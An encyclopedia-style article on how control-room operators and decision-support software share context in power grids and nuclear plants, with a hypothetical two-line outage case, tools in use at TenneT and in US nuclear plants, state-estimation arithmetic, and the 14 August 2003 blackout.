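# Context sharing between human operators and intelligent decision-support systems in critical-infrastructure control

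## What operators and assistants each know, and why it matters

In critical-infrastructure control, context sharing is the exchange of facts, assumptions, goals and constraints between the people who run a power grid, nuclear plant, pipeline or chemical works and the software that advises them. It matters because neither side has all the information needed for a decision. Software may calculate in seconds what would take a person a day, but the network diagram it uses may have gone out of date that morning. An operator may know about a repair that a colleague arranged by telephone but not how old the data behind a recommendation are. Psychologists, linguists and control engineers have studied the problem, mostly under other names, and much of the vocabulary comes from studies of human teams.

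### The control room and its assistants

An *operator* monitors an industrial process or network from a control room and is responsible for acting on it. Sensors in the field send in flows, pressures, temperatures and the positions of switches and valves, and alarms go off when a reading crosses a limit. The operator can open a circuit breaker or close a valve many kilometres away. Written procedures cover the problems that somebody foresaw. For many of the others, the operator phones field crews, neighbouring control rooms, power producers or maintenance planners. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, drew on observation at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid of the Netherlands and a large part of Germany. Planned maintenance often dominates the day shift there, and a major intervention can take hours when outside parties must agree to it.

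An *assistant* is software that diagnoses, predicts or recommends for an operator. It may use hand-written rules, optimisation, machine learning or a language model. Grid operators had few such tools until recently. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who work out remedies by hand, from experience, and then check them in a simulator. An assistant can try far more remedies than a person has time for. Other assistants monitor for faults, or find the right page among millions.

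*Context* is the set of facts, assumptions, goals and constraints that determine what a reading or a recommendation means for the decision at hand. The same rising tank level can mean a fault on one day and a planned filling on another. Grid operators need a lot of context to deal with congestion, which arises when the flow on a line exceeds what the line can safely carry. Mussi and colleagues' list includes present loads, breaker positions, the remedies available and how long equipment must rest before it can switch again. It also includes maintenance schedules (and how critical each job is), forecasts of generation and demand, market signals, and outside events such as storms, protests or the Olympics. Some of this information reaches a computer automatically, but some is in a calendar, an e-mail or somebody's memory.

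A grid configuration can satisfy every equation in a program and still be one that no experienced operator would use. Operators' reasons for rejecting such proposals show how much of their knowledge is held in memory. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators possible configurations and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers then wrote the answers into operational constraints for optimisation software.

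*Shared context* is the part of the context that the operator and assistant both hold and agree on, and that the operator knows the assistant holds. (A program "holds" or "knows" a fact only in the sense that the fact is in the data its calculations use.) The definition does not require the assistant to know what the operator knows, because an assistant can give sound advice without that information.

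### A town on two lines

In a hypothetical case, two equal parallel lines, A and B, supply a town that draws 400 MW. A repair crew phones the control room to ask to work on line B, and the operator agrees and takes B out of service. Staff on this grid enter B's status by hand, and nobody has updated it yet, so the assistant's model still shows B in service.

The operator's memory and the assistant's arithmetic are both correct. But the assistant divides the town's load between two lines when line A is carrying all of it, so any advice it gives about line A assumes too low a load.

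Suppose the operator now enters the outage, but the screen does not show whether the latest recommendation came before or after the entry. The assistant may have the same information as the operator, but the operator still cannot tell whether to use the recommendation. The last condition in the definition, that the operator knows what information the assistant has, is therefore not met. Delivering data reliably to the model solves only part of the problem if the system never confirms this to the operator.

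### Three ideas from the study of people

*Situation awareness* means perceiving the state of the process, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley described these three levels in a 1995 account that became the standard one. In the two-line case, the operator perceives that B is out and reads the load on A, understands that the town now depends on A alone, and projects that a fault on A would black out the town. The assistant's only error is at the first level, where it has one wrong status. Its later steps follow correctly from that status, so the result can look sound on the screen.

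Operators go through these levels repeatedly, in what Koster describes as a continuous cycle of updating and reinterpreting. Koster also notes that experienced people take shortcuts through this cycle. Endsley's levels do not cover how two parties come to understand a situation in the same way.

*Common ground* is what the parties to a joint activity know, believe and assume together, and keep up to date as they work. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, explains how people build it in conversation. One person says something, and the other shows that they have understood with a nod, a fitting reply or a repetition. They continue until both believe that the understanding is good enough for their purpose. Control rooms make this a routine in which the receiver of an instruction repeats it back and the sender confirms it. Clark and Brennan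 also compared media. A telephone call lets the parties check each other's understanding at once, but a third party can't review it later unless someone records it. The two people on the call about line B could therefore understand each other well without the assistant's model being updated.

A conversational assistant adds another risk, because its replies can look like a colleague's confirmation. If the operator types that B is out and a language model replies that it has understood, the reply shows only that the language model produced an acknowledgement. The program that calculates line loads may be separate and still treat B as in service.

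In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2005), Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods extended the idea of common ground from conversation to work. They argued that people who depend on each other's actions must be predictable to one another, accept redirection, and keep repairing their common ground, because it decays as events move on. They also described how common ground can fail without anybody noticing. One party assumes that the other knows a certain fact. The other does not know it and is unaware that anything is missing, so does not ask, and the first party takes the silence as confirmation.

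The two-line case fits this pattern closely. The operator assumes that the outage is in the model. The assistant issues its usual recommendations with no query about B, and the operator takes the normal-looking screen as confirmation. Common ground in the full sense requires each side to hold beliefs about what the other believes. Few people would attribute such beliefs to a load-flow program, but this pattern of failure requires only an operator who makes an assumption and software with no routine for questioning a doubtful status.

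*Shared mental models* are longer-lasting. A mental model is an understanding of how something works that lets a person predict what it will do. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse argued in the early 1990s that a team coordinates well, even with little time to talk, when its members have compatible models of the equipment, the task and each other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to operators who work with AI. According to the paper, these operators need models of the network, the assistant's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how colleagues' decisions connect.

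In the two-line case, an operator who knows that the assistant relies on a manual entry for B's status has a reason to check it after the telephone call, before any alarm or odd recommendation. Training can teach this once, but the operator has to attend to the status itself every time it changes. Operators need both kinds of knowledge, because someone who understands the software very well can still forget which entries are missing today.

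### The same picture, or the right pieces

Researchers disagree about what a team should aim for. On one view, *shared situation awareness*, team members should all understand the situation in the same way. In Endsley's narrower version, members need the same understanding only where their jobs overlap, and each also needs to know whatever else their own job requires.

From 2006 onwards, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues proposed *distributed situation awareness* instead. In their theory, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds the information it needs, which must be compatible with what the other parts hold but not necessarily identical, and the system depends on information reaching the right place at the right moment. They argue that two people looking at the same display will take different things from it because they have different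 goals. Endsley objected in 2015 that instruments contain data but only people can be aware, and that she had never said people's pictures of a situation must be identical.

For the two lines, both theories lead to the same fix, because the operator and the assistant both need B's status and the assistant has the wrong one. Neither theory would require sending the assistant the reason for the repair if it has no bearing on the flows. The theories differ more in how an investigator would proceed. Under the first, the investigator lists what both parties need and compares what each holds. Under the second, the investigator traces the missing item from the telephone call onwards and asks where it should have gone.

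Taken crudely, the demand for one picture becomes a reason to put everything on everybody's screen, and control rooms already display too much. The distributed view carries the opposite risk, that people will be satisfied that the information was "in the system" even if it never reached the part that needed it. The operator knew about the outage of B, for example, but the assistant's calculation didn't include it. Koster favours a later framework that borrows from both views, in which human and machine each keep their own cycle of perceiving, understanding and projecting, and exchange what they find. For an engineer specifying an interface, the useful compromise is probably to require agreement only on the items that both sides need for the decision at hand.

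### Teammate or tool

A second dispute concerns what to call the software. Koster argues that people and AI should make decisions as partners, whereas in older automation the person was the operator and the software was a tool. On this view, conventional automation has fixed functions and copes badly with unforeseen events, while a teammate adapts, takes the initiative when needed, and can explain itself and take correction.

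The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued the opposite for years, most fully in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that computers are not people, and that designers who treat them as teammates end up imitating human behaviour when they should be building powerful tools that people control. He also worries about responsibility, which stays with the same people when the computer is a tool. Koster shares this concern, warning that if software takes over more of the decisions and the roles stay vague, operators may take the blame for failures they had no real means to prevent.

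Leyli-abadi and colleagues avoid the related debate over whether a machine without motives or moral obligations can be trustworthy. They treat trustworthiness as compliance with stated ethical requirements, which an assessor can check. A similar approach works reasonably well for the term "teammate". An engineer can specify most of what advocates of the term want as functions, without calling the assistant a teammate: it accepts a correction, asks about a doubtful status, and shows the limits of its data.

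Calling the assistant a "colleague" or a "tool" affects what people expect of it, including what they expect it to know. An operator who thinks of it as a colleague may half-consciously assume that it heard the call about line B, as a person at the next desk would have. Designers who think of it only as a tool may never build a way for the operator to tell it anything. "Tool" is the more accurate description of the products now in control rooms.

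### Who decides and who acts

More depends on the division of work than on the name. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out three modes.

In the first, which they call AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers and combines information, directs attention and may offer a set of possible decisions. The operator carries out every action. A gap in the assistant's context can still mislead, but it can affect the plant only through the actions of an operator who may know better.

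The second mode is joint human-AI decision-making, in which the operator and the software can each observe, decide and act, sometimes in parallel on the same task. Communication has to run in both directions because each side needs an up-to-date account of who is doing what, when and how. The shared context therefore includes the other party's current actions as well as the state of the network. The boundary with the first mode is not sharp, because a joint arrangement may, for the sake of mutual learning, fall back to specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or modifies.

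Full AI-based control, the third mode, gives the software self-contained functions that run without intervention. Each function is simple enough for the operator to understand, and the operator combines them to get a job done. After a fault, control has to drop to a lower level of automation at which the operator can intervene in detail. In the two-line case, software in this mode could switch equipment on the assumption that B was carrying half the load, and the one person who knew otherwise might learn of the switching only afterwards.

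Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that the right division depends on the domain, the situation and the abilities of both parties, and that designers have to work it out each time. They do not rank the modes from worst to best.

### What is in use in 2026

Some of the tools on the market and in service run calculations using a model of the grid or plant and its expected or current state, while others search documents.

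GridOptions, at TenneT, is of the first kind and was one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. It looks for ways to relieve congestion by rearranging the connections inside substations so that power takes another route. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, with nine controllable substations. It supports the security check that operators make each evening for the next day, and it uses TenneT's operational grid models and power forecasts, not live measurements.

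The method has several steps:

- A fast approximate calculation screens the possible arrangements for every time step of the day, both with all equipment in service and with any one element lost (engineers call the second test N-1).
- An optimiser strings the arrangements together into day-long strategies. It trades line loads off against the amount of switching, with many different weightings, so that no single idea of "best" decides the result.
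- A selection step groups similar strategies and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use.
- TenneT's regular simulator recalculates the line loads for these more exactly, and a dashboard shows the strategies side by side.

In TenneT's first deployment, the full search took too long to run every day, and new strategies each evening would have overloaded the operators, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they use it. So the developers ran the search offline and gave the operators a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with them. Only the loads are new each day. Even so, fairly simple strategies often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

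Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice to the operator, who may have information that was not available during the computation. A repair agreed by telephone the next morning is one example. They also write that day-ahead data is usually flawed, and propose checking strategies against real-time snapshots in a later version. Leyli-abadi and colleagues place GridOptions only in the first of their modes, and Koster makes the same criticism, that context and recommendations go to the operator and nothing comes back.

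TenneT has since rebuilt some of the underlying software. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that a platform named ReFlow reached production in March 2026 and runs the Dutch grid's standard security analyses at least ten times faster than its predecessor. It uses domestic and foreign network models and operational forecasts. Operators do not see ReFlow itself, but a new interface, Nexus, is in development to give them a single view of grid security and congestion. Faster analyses can use more recent inputs, but they still cannot account for facts that nobody has entered.

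Tools that read a plant's live data and explain their findings in words are at an earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has developed PRO-AID, which monitors plant equipment in real time and diagnoses faults using facility data and physics-based models. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, a language model then explains the diagnosis in plain words, while a separate symbolic program restricts the model's output to prevent made-up claims.

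Document search has spread much faster, especially in the US nuclear industry. Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. Early adopters in the pilot included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts: one answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the other finds relevant operating experience by meaning instead of by keyword. Three industry bodies collaborated on NIVA, and their member plants can use it. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that the purpose is to help workers do more and never to replace them.

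In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to integrate AI into their operations during the year, and that most did. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. "Operations" here means the business of running a nuclear company, much of which is paperwork. The IEEE Spectrum article stresses that the language models of NIVA and of Nuclearn, a rival with more than 65 US partners, give their output to people and are not used to operate the plant.

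Atomic Canyon's other product, Neutron, gets somewhat closer. It connects to a station's own licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California has had it since its deployment there was announced in November 2024. It is meant to cut document searches at the plant from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. But a repair record is not a live reading, and it appears only once somebody has filed it. If line B had belonged to such a station, a tool of this kind could have found the procedure for taking it out of service and every earlier fault on it, but would have had no sign that it was out that morning. World Nuclear News reports that a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA is also in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026.

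## Finding out which context a decision needs

Anyone who builds or buys an assistant has to choose which data to connect to it. It is safer to start from the decision than from the existing data feeds. A list of those feeds would miss line B's outage, which the operator agreed by telephone, and might include hundreds of readings with no bearing on the town's supply. Engineers and psychologists have several methods for analyzing a control-room decision, and most of them begin with an operator talking.

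### Thinking aloud

In the think-aloud method, operators say what they are thinking while they work, and a researcher takes notes. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen used it in the 1970s with experienced workers at thermal power stations. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) reports that the workers said very little about how they reached their conclusions and seldom mentioned plans or alternatives. Mostly they stated what they knew about the plant, the task or the next action, as if it were obvious. They revealed more of their reasoning when the task was unfamiliar.

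Those bare statements are useful for an inventory of context, because each one names something the operator relied on. Silences are more of a problem, because a person who acts without comment may be relying on facts too familiar to mention, and an assistant will not have them unless somebody writes them down. An analyst should therefore observe some awkward cases as well as routine ones. Westerbeck and colleagues asked operators why they would refuse a proposed grid configuration, which is another way to uncover this knowledge.

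### The decision ladder and the abstraction hierarchy

Rasmussen arranged the workers' statements into a sequence called the *decision ladder*. On its left leg, the operator notices that something needs attention, gathers information and identifies the state of the system. At the top, the operator weighs the likely consequences against the goals and settles on a target. On the right leg, the operator chooses tasks, plans a procedure and carries it out.

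Experienced people rarely go through every step of the ladder. *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1982) describes how they jump from one state of knowledge to another by habit or association. These jumps save time in familiar cases but can lead to mistakes in less familiar ones. An operator who has seen line A trip several times, always with line B available to supply the town, may react just as calmly to the next alarm when B is out.

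The ladder sets out the steps in a decision but not who does them. An analyst can list the facts that each step needs before deciding which steps to give to the assistant.

The *abstraction hierarchy* describes the plant instead of the decision. It usually has five levels, the lowest of which covers the physical form and location of the equipment. Above it are the electrical, mechanical or chemical processes in each component, then standard functions such as heat transfer, then the flows of mass, energy and information through the whole plant, and finally the plant's purpose. Rasmussen and Lind observed that disturbances spread upwards through these levels, while targets are passed down from the plant's purpose.

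The same fault therefore calls for different context depending on the decision. Someone trying to keep production going needs to know which flow has dropped, while someone sending out a repair crew needs to know which part broke and where it is. Rasmussen and Lind admitted that this is circular, because the right level depends on the goal, and the goal depends on a state the operator has yet to identify. Lind later argued in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003) that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems. It is still adequate as a checklist for an inventory.

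### Six levels on a timeline

Neither tool shows when anything happens. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated...* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) draws on both, and on research into situation awareness, to develop the *Joint Control Framework*. The analyst first lists the processes under control and the people and machines that control them, then identifies the levels at which people and machines interact. Finally, the analyst draws the episode as a "score" with six parallel lines, like sheet music, and marks each perception, decision and action on the line where it belongs.

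| Level | What belongs there | In the two-line case |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Planned maintenance, or an emergency |
| 5. Effects | What the whole activity is for | Keeping the town supplied |
| 4. Values | Performance measures and trade-offs | How close line A is to its limit; cost against risk |
| 3. Generic | Plans and patterns that apply to many cases | The usual way to take one of two parallel lines out of service |
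| 2. Implementation | A specific plan with its resources and constraints | Today's switching sequence and the crew's working hours |
| 1. Physical | Objects, their state and direct action on them | The open breakers at the ends of line B |

The score reveals mismatches between the level of a decision and the level of the information behind it. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a prototype for managing drone traffic over a city. A heat map shows the operator how crowded the airspace is, and the operator can set a limit on crowding directly, so information, decision and action are all at level 4. Without the heat map, the operator would see only individual drones and would have to work out the crowding from their positions. An operator who sees an open-breaker symbol for B must likewise work out whether the town can safely depend on A.

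The opposite gap occurs when software presents a high-level conclusion that the operator doubts. The operator then needs to be able to trace the conclusion down to the underlying facts and see how each level follows from the one below.

When Lundberg and Johansson published the framework, they had not taken it through a complete design cycle or measured how much work it takes compared with other methods. Researchers have since used it to design tools and to score how operators behave when using them.

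### An overload that nobody forecast

Koster used the framework to score a real incident at TenneT. The load on one branch of the grid rose to 110% of its limit. The operator held off, began to prepare a backup plan and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion. At 120%, the alarms confirmed that he had to act. He tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough. Redispatch, in which the grid company pays producers to change their output, would take too long, and a forced shutdown was too risky. He then isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the overload but left the section without a backup.

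He then arranged redispatch with two producers to cover a surplus of 50 MW and looked for the cause. One facility had declared that it would produce nothing but was delivering 70 MW.

The score shows the software only displaying values or running calculations that the operator asks for. Both the declaration and the measurement were in TenneT's systems, but no program compared them at any step in the episode. The operator found the contradiction by searching separate tools after the emergency was under control. An analyst who had asked beforehand what the forecast depends on could have listed "declared output, checked against measured output" as an item of context.

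### Three time horizons at TenneT

The incident comes from fieldwork that also informed *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). Two think-aloud sessions took place in a TenneT control room with senior operators, who handle most congestion, and regional operators, who look after maintenance and switching in their own areas. Koster reports observing eight operators and talking with four over two half-shifts, with a crew handover in between. He saved his questions for quiet moments to avoid disturbing critical work, so the explanations of the busiest minutes are partly recollections.

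Koster and colleagues found that operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but the weather forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. As real time approaches, the uncertainty falls and the time pressure rises. The researchers designed a separate pattern of collaboration for each of three time horizons.

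The real-time pattern deals with an unplanned outage. It goes as follows:

1. The software detects that an element of the grid has failed and that the grid is in serious breach of its safety limits. So far the operator has received nothing.
2. The software sends a notification that conveys the urgency. The operator now has the fact of the failure and its severity.
3. The operator identifies the problem and decides to act at once. Nothing goes back to the software, which has no sign that anyone has responded.
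4. The operator looks at remedial plans that the software prepared earlier, from calculations for the loss of one element (N-1). These pass from machine to human ready-made.
5. The operator wants a quick check with the latest data and with a further element lost (N-2). The operator sends the software two constraints: finish in under five minutes, and concentrate on one region.
6. The software runs the restricted search and returns the options with their trade-offs.
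7. The operator judges how well each option works and chooses one. No step reports the choice back to the software.

Only step 5 gives the software any of the operator's own knowledge, and that is limited to a time limit and a region. Suppose that another line, C, has tripped while B is out and nobody has entered B's outage. The software counts one lost element and tests the loss of a second. Two are already out, so any option it returns may rely on B, which a repair crew is working on. Using the most recent data does not help, because the most recent entry for B is wrong. A designer who adopts this pattern should let the operator declare equipment unavailable in the same step, with no more effort than picking the region.

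Oddly, the scoring has the software present its results at level 1 and the operator evaluate them at level 4, which would leave the operator to connect the two levels when time is shortest. The scoring may be imprecise, since trade-offs belong at level 4 by definition, but the display should still show the effect on safety and cost directly.

In the intraday pattern, the operator and the software exchange information several times. The software forecasts congestion. The operator notices that one substation arrangement appears in most of the effective strategies, fixes that arrangement, and asks for a new search around it. The operator then fixes a second substation and searches again for ways to deal with the remaining congestion. This produces a set of plans to use one after another as conditions change. The operator also instructs the software to repeat the calculations with each new forecast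 and to raise an alert when the plans' limits are exceeded.

A day ahead, the operator starts with four forecasts that all predict congestion but differ on where it will occur and how severe it will be. The operator selects two of them, receives different solutions for each, and has the software test each set of solutions against the other forecast. The pattern ends with a robust plan that the operator deliberately delays carrying out. The operator contributes mostly at the top levels, by deciding which futures are worth preparing for.

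Koster and colleagues call their design study a first step, and nobody has tested the patterns in operation. Control-room experts helped write the patterns, and engineers on the GridOptions project checked that they were realistic. Two specialists then reviewed a mock-up of the interface in hour-long online sessions, but Koster could not get working operators to take part. One reviewer, the tool's lead engineer, doubted that operators should steer the search so much, because an optimiser with the proper constraints ideally does a perfect job alone. That may be right, but somebody still has to supply the constraints, and only the operator knows some of them. The inverse relation between time and uncertainty is plausible even though the evidence covers only two half-shifts, but the patterns built on it are better treated as proposals to test in a simulator.

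### A context inventory for the two lines

A *context inventory* lists the context one decision needs. The analyst builds it by going along the timeline and asking what each perception, decision and action depends on. For each item, the analyst records who holds it, how it reaches the other side, how quickly it goes out of date and what happens if it is missing.

The inventory below is for deciding, during the repair, whether the town can stay on line A alone until line B returns. As before, the town draws 400 MW and the assistant's model shows both lines in service.

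| Item | Who holds it | How it reaches the other side | When it goes out of date | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line B is out | Operator, from the telephone call | Manual entry in the network model | The moment anyone switches B | The assistant puts 200 MW on line A instead of 400 |
| Measured load on line A | Operator, from the sensors | Live data feed, if the assistant has one | Within seconds | The assistant has nothing to check its 200 MW against |
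| When B can return, and how fast the crew could restore it in an emergency | Repair crew, then operator | Telephone to the operator; a field in the outage entry for the assistant | Whenever the job runs late or the crew opens up more equipment | The assistant may plan the evening with B back in service |
| The town's expected demand | Assistant, from the forecast | Chart on the operator's screen | With each new forecast, or sooner if the weather turns | The operator cannot tell whether A can carry the evening peak |
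| Which entries and which forecast the latest recommendation used | Assistant | List with times, next to the recommendation | With every new entry or forecast | The operator cannot tell whether the recommendation includes the outage |
| The decision to accept a period without a backup line | Operator | No usual route; the assistant needs an input for it | When the load, the weather or the repair changes | The assistant keeps proposing remedies for a risk the operator has already accepted |

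The fourth column covers two kinds of ageing. A forecast loses value steadily, so its age is a fair guide to its quality. A line's status stays correct for weeks and then becomes wrong in a second, so a time stamp is little evidence that it is still correct. The designer needs some event, such as the end of the telephone call, to prompt the operator to update it.

The last column helps to set priorities. The first row has the highest priority because an error there halves the assistant's figure for the load on A, and a single entry corrects it. The last row is less urgent, although operators will probably learn to ignore an assistant that keeps objecting to a settled decision.

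The reason for the repair would belong in the inventory only if the crew had found a defect that line A is likely to share, since the operator might then want to load A less heavily. No analyst will foresee every such case. Lundberg and Johansson argue that a system that always provides the right information at the right time would need perfect anticipation, which is impossible in a process open to breakdowns and sudden changes of weather. An inventory can settle what the operator and the assistant exchange by default, but the operator also needs a way to look up and supply information that it doesn't cover. Each surprise in service is a reason to add to the inventory.

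### What the sensors leave out

The most common shortcut is to copy the inventory from the list of sensor readings, which would produce only one of the six rows in the table above. The operators Koster watched used maintenance schedules, a graph of electricity prices, a public rain radar, handover notes, informal reminders and the telephone. Some of these change what the operator does. If prices are about to fall so low that producers would have to pay to deliver power, many will cut their output. An operator who expects this may leave a forecast overload to clear by itself, while an assistant without the price forecast would recommend switching.

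Operators also need something to compare sensor readings with. In the TenneT incident, a meter correctly recorded the 70 MW, but only somebody who also knew that the producer had declared zero could see that this was a problem.

### One list for every time horizon

The other common mistake is to use a single inventory of context for every decision about the same equipment. A day before the repair of line B, for example, operators can still decide whether to go ahead. TenneT postpones planned maintenance that would cause congestion it can't resolve, so the useful context is whether the job can wait, how the forecasts differ and what else is due that day. Today's load on line A is of little use for that decision.

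On the day of the repair, the expected return time and the evening demand matter most, and there is still time to arrange redispatch. If line A then trips, the town has no supply, and the operator needs to know how soon the crew can get clear of line B and make it safe to switch on. The cost of moving the job to another day no longer matters.

A combined list would put most of these items in front of the operator at the wrong time. Koster saw operators watch little except the bar chart of line loads during a congestion event, and he judged that longer-term information would only have got in their way. Forecasts at TenneT ran only every one to three hours, which may be often enough for planning the next day's work but is too slow for an overload that develops in minutes. The same item can therefore need a different update rate at each horizon, and the inventory should give the rate for each.

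## Giving the assistant the plant's state and the operator's knowledge

Once an analyst has listed the context a decision needs, someone has to get it into the software. Measurements arrive automatically every few seconds, but engineers have to put documents into a form that a program can search. Much of what operators know reaches the assistant only if they enter it themselves.

### State estimation

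Some lines in every power grid have no meter, and every meter is slightly off. A *state estimator* is a program that computes the most likely state of a grid from measurements and a model of what is connected. Other software uses its results, especially *contingency analysis*, which calculates what would happen if a line or power station failed. An assistant that starts from the same results will repeat any error in them.

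The estimator looks for the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / sᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the measurement from meter i, hᵢ(x) is the value the model predicts for that meter in state x, and sᵢ is the meter's expected error. Dividing by sᵢ² gives more accurate meters more weight. On a real grid, x contains the voltage at every junction, which can mean thousands of numbers.

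For the town on two lines, x can be a single number, the town's load. The lines are equal, so with both in service the model predicts x/2 on line A, x/2 on line B and x for the total supply. But B is out, and the three meters read 400, 0 and 400 MW. Suppose that each has an expected error of 10 MW. The best fit is x = 400 MW, so the model expects 200 MW on each line:

- Line A: (400 − 200)² / 10² = 400
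- Line B: (0 − 200)² / 10² = 400
- Total supply: (400 − 400)² / 10² = 0

The sum is 800. Engineers compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a sum to expect from ordinary meter error. The distribution depends on the "degrees of freedom", the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, which is 3 − 1 = 2 here. Meter error alone would then push the sum above about 6 only 5% of the time, so 800 sets off the alarm.

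The mismatch could mean that line B is out or that both line meters are wrong by 200 MW in opposite directions. Automatically removing suspicious readings doesn't help, because the two line meters look equally bad. If the program drops line A's meter, the best fit gives the wrong load, 320 MW, and the sum is still 320. If an engineer instead changes B's status to "out", the sum falls to zero, which is strong evidence for the outage, but somebody has to think of trying it.

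The test also depends on how much power is flowing. For a town load of L megawatts, the wrong status produces a sum of L²/200, which stays below 6 until the load reaches about 35 MW. A mistaken entry made at night, when the load is low, could go unnoticed until morning. If the only meter measures total supply, the model always fits its reading perfectly, so the test never detects the error.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

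An incorrect line status helped keep a regional control room from seeing the state of its grid on the day of a blackout that left 50 million people without power (Shepard, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, 2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* called it the largest outage in North American history. The official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and telephone transcripts.

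FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. MISO, the Midwest's regional coordinator, oversaw that grid's reliability. PJM did the same for a neighbouring region that included American Electric Power (AEP), which shared several lines with FirstEnergy.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230 kV line belonging to another utility was out of service, but the model still showed it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the error, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

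At 14:02 the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree and tripped. The line was in PJM's region, and its status was not automatically linked to MISO's estimator either. At about 14:40 MISO's staff noticed that the estimator was not running and turned the trigger back on, but the estimator could not reach a solution. At 15:09 a system engineer told the MISO operator that Stuart-Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The operator wrongly replied that the line was in service.

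The engineer kept trying to get a solution with the line in service until about 15:29, when the operator called PJM to check. (The report's list of events puts the call at 15:31 to 15:33.) PJM confirmed that the line was out. Once the line's status was corrected, the estimator solved, and the contingency analysis followed at 15:41. Both were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

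The loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The task force found that the line mattered only because its wrong status helped stop the estimator. Operators can therefore lose warnings about one part of a grid because of wrong data about another part that has no significant effect on it.

FirstEnergy had a different failure. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and no program monitored the alarm system. Measurements kept coming in, and FirstEnergy's computers kept sending them to MISO and AEP. The operators could have found the changes by searching one display after another, but they did not know they needed to.

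The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarm software was still frozen. The server's diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff considered the job done and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

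Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main lines into Cleveland. Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32 and Star-South Canton at 15:41, all because of overgrown trees. MISO received the new breaker positions for Harding-Chamberlin, but its software could not yet use them to identify a line outage. Another MISO tool still modelled the line as in service and so predicted no overload if Hanna-Juniper failed. This was the same kind of error as in the two-line case, and it went uncorrected until Hanna-Juniper failed.

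People outside the control room noticed the trouble and telephoned:

| Time | Caller | Information | What FirstEnergy's operators did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star-South Canton tripped at 14:27 and came back | Replied that they had seen nothing at their end; discussed it at 14:51 and let it drop |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirms the trip | Replied that without an alarm they saw no problem |
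| From 15:35 | Two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and signs of faults | Began to suspect a problem, but on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO | Star-Juniper will overload if Hanna-Juniper fails | Looked into it, but neither side knew at the start of the call that Hanna-Juniper had failed four minutes earlier |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has caused a fault on Eastlake-Juniper | Saw power flowing on that line and were confused; the fault was on Hanna-Juniper |
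| 15:45 | AEP | More lines are overloaded | Recognised that Star-South Canton was out |
| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis-Star appears to be overloaded | Could not confirm it and blamed AEP |

The operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, more than the callers. They concluded that nothing had happened, but the lack of alarms meant only that the software had sent them nothing. AEP made the opposite mistake at 15:20, when it dismissed its own correct reading as a fluke after FirstEnergy's second denial.

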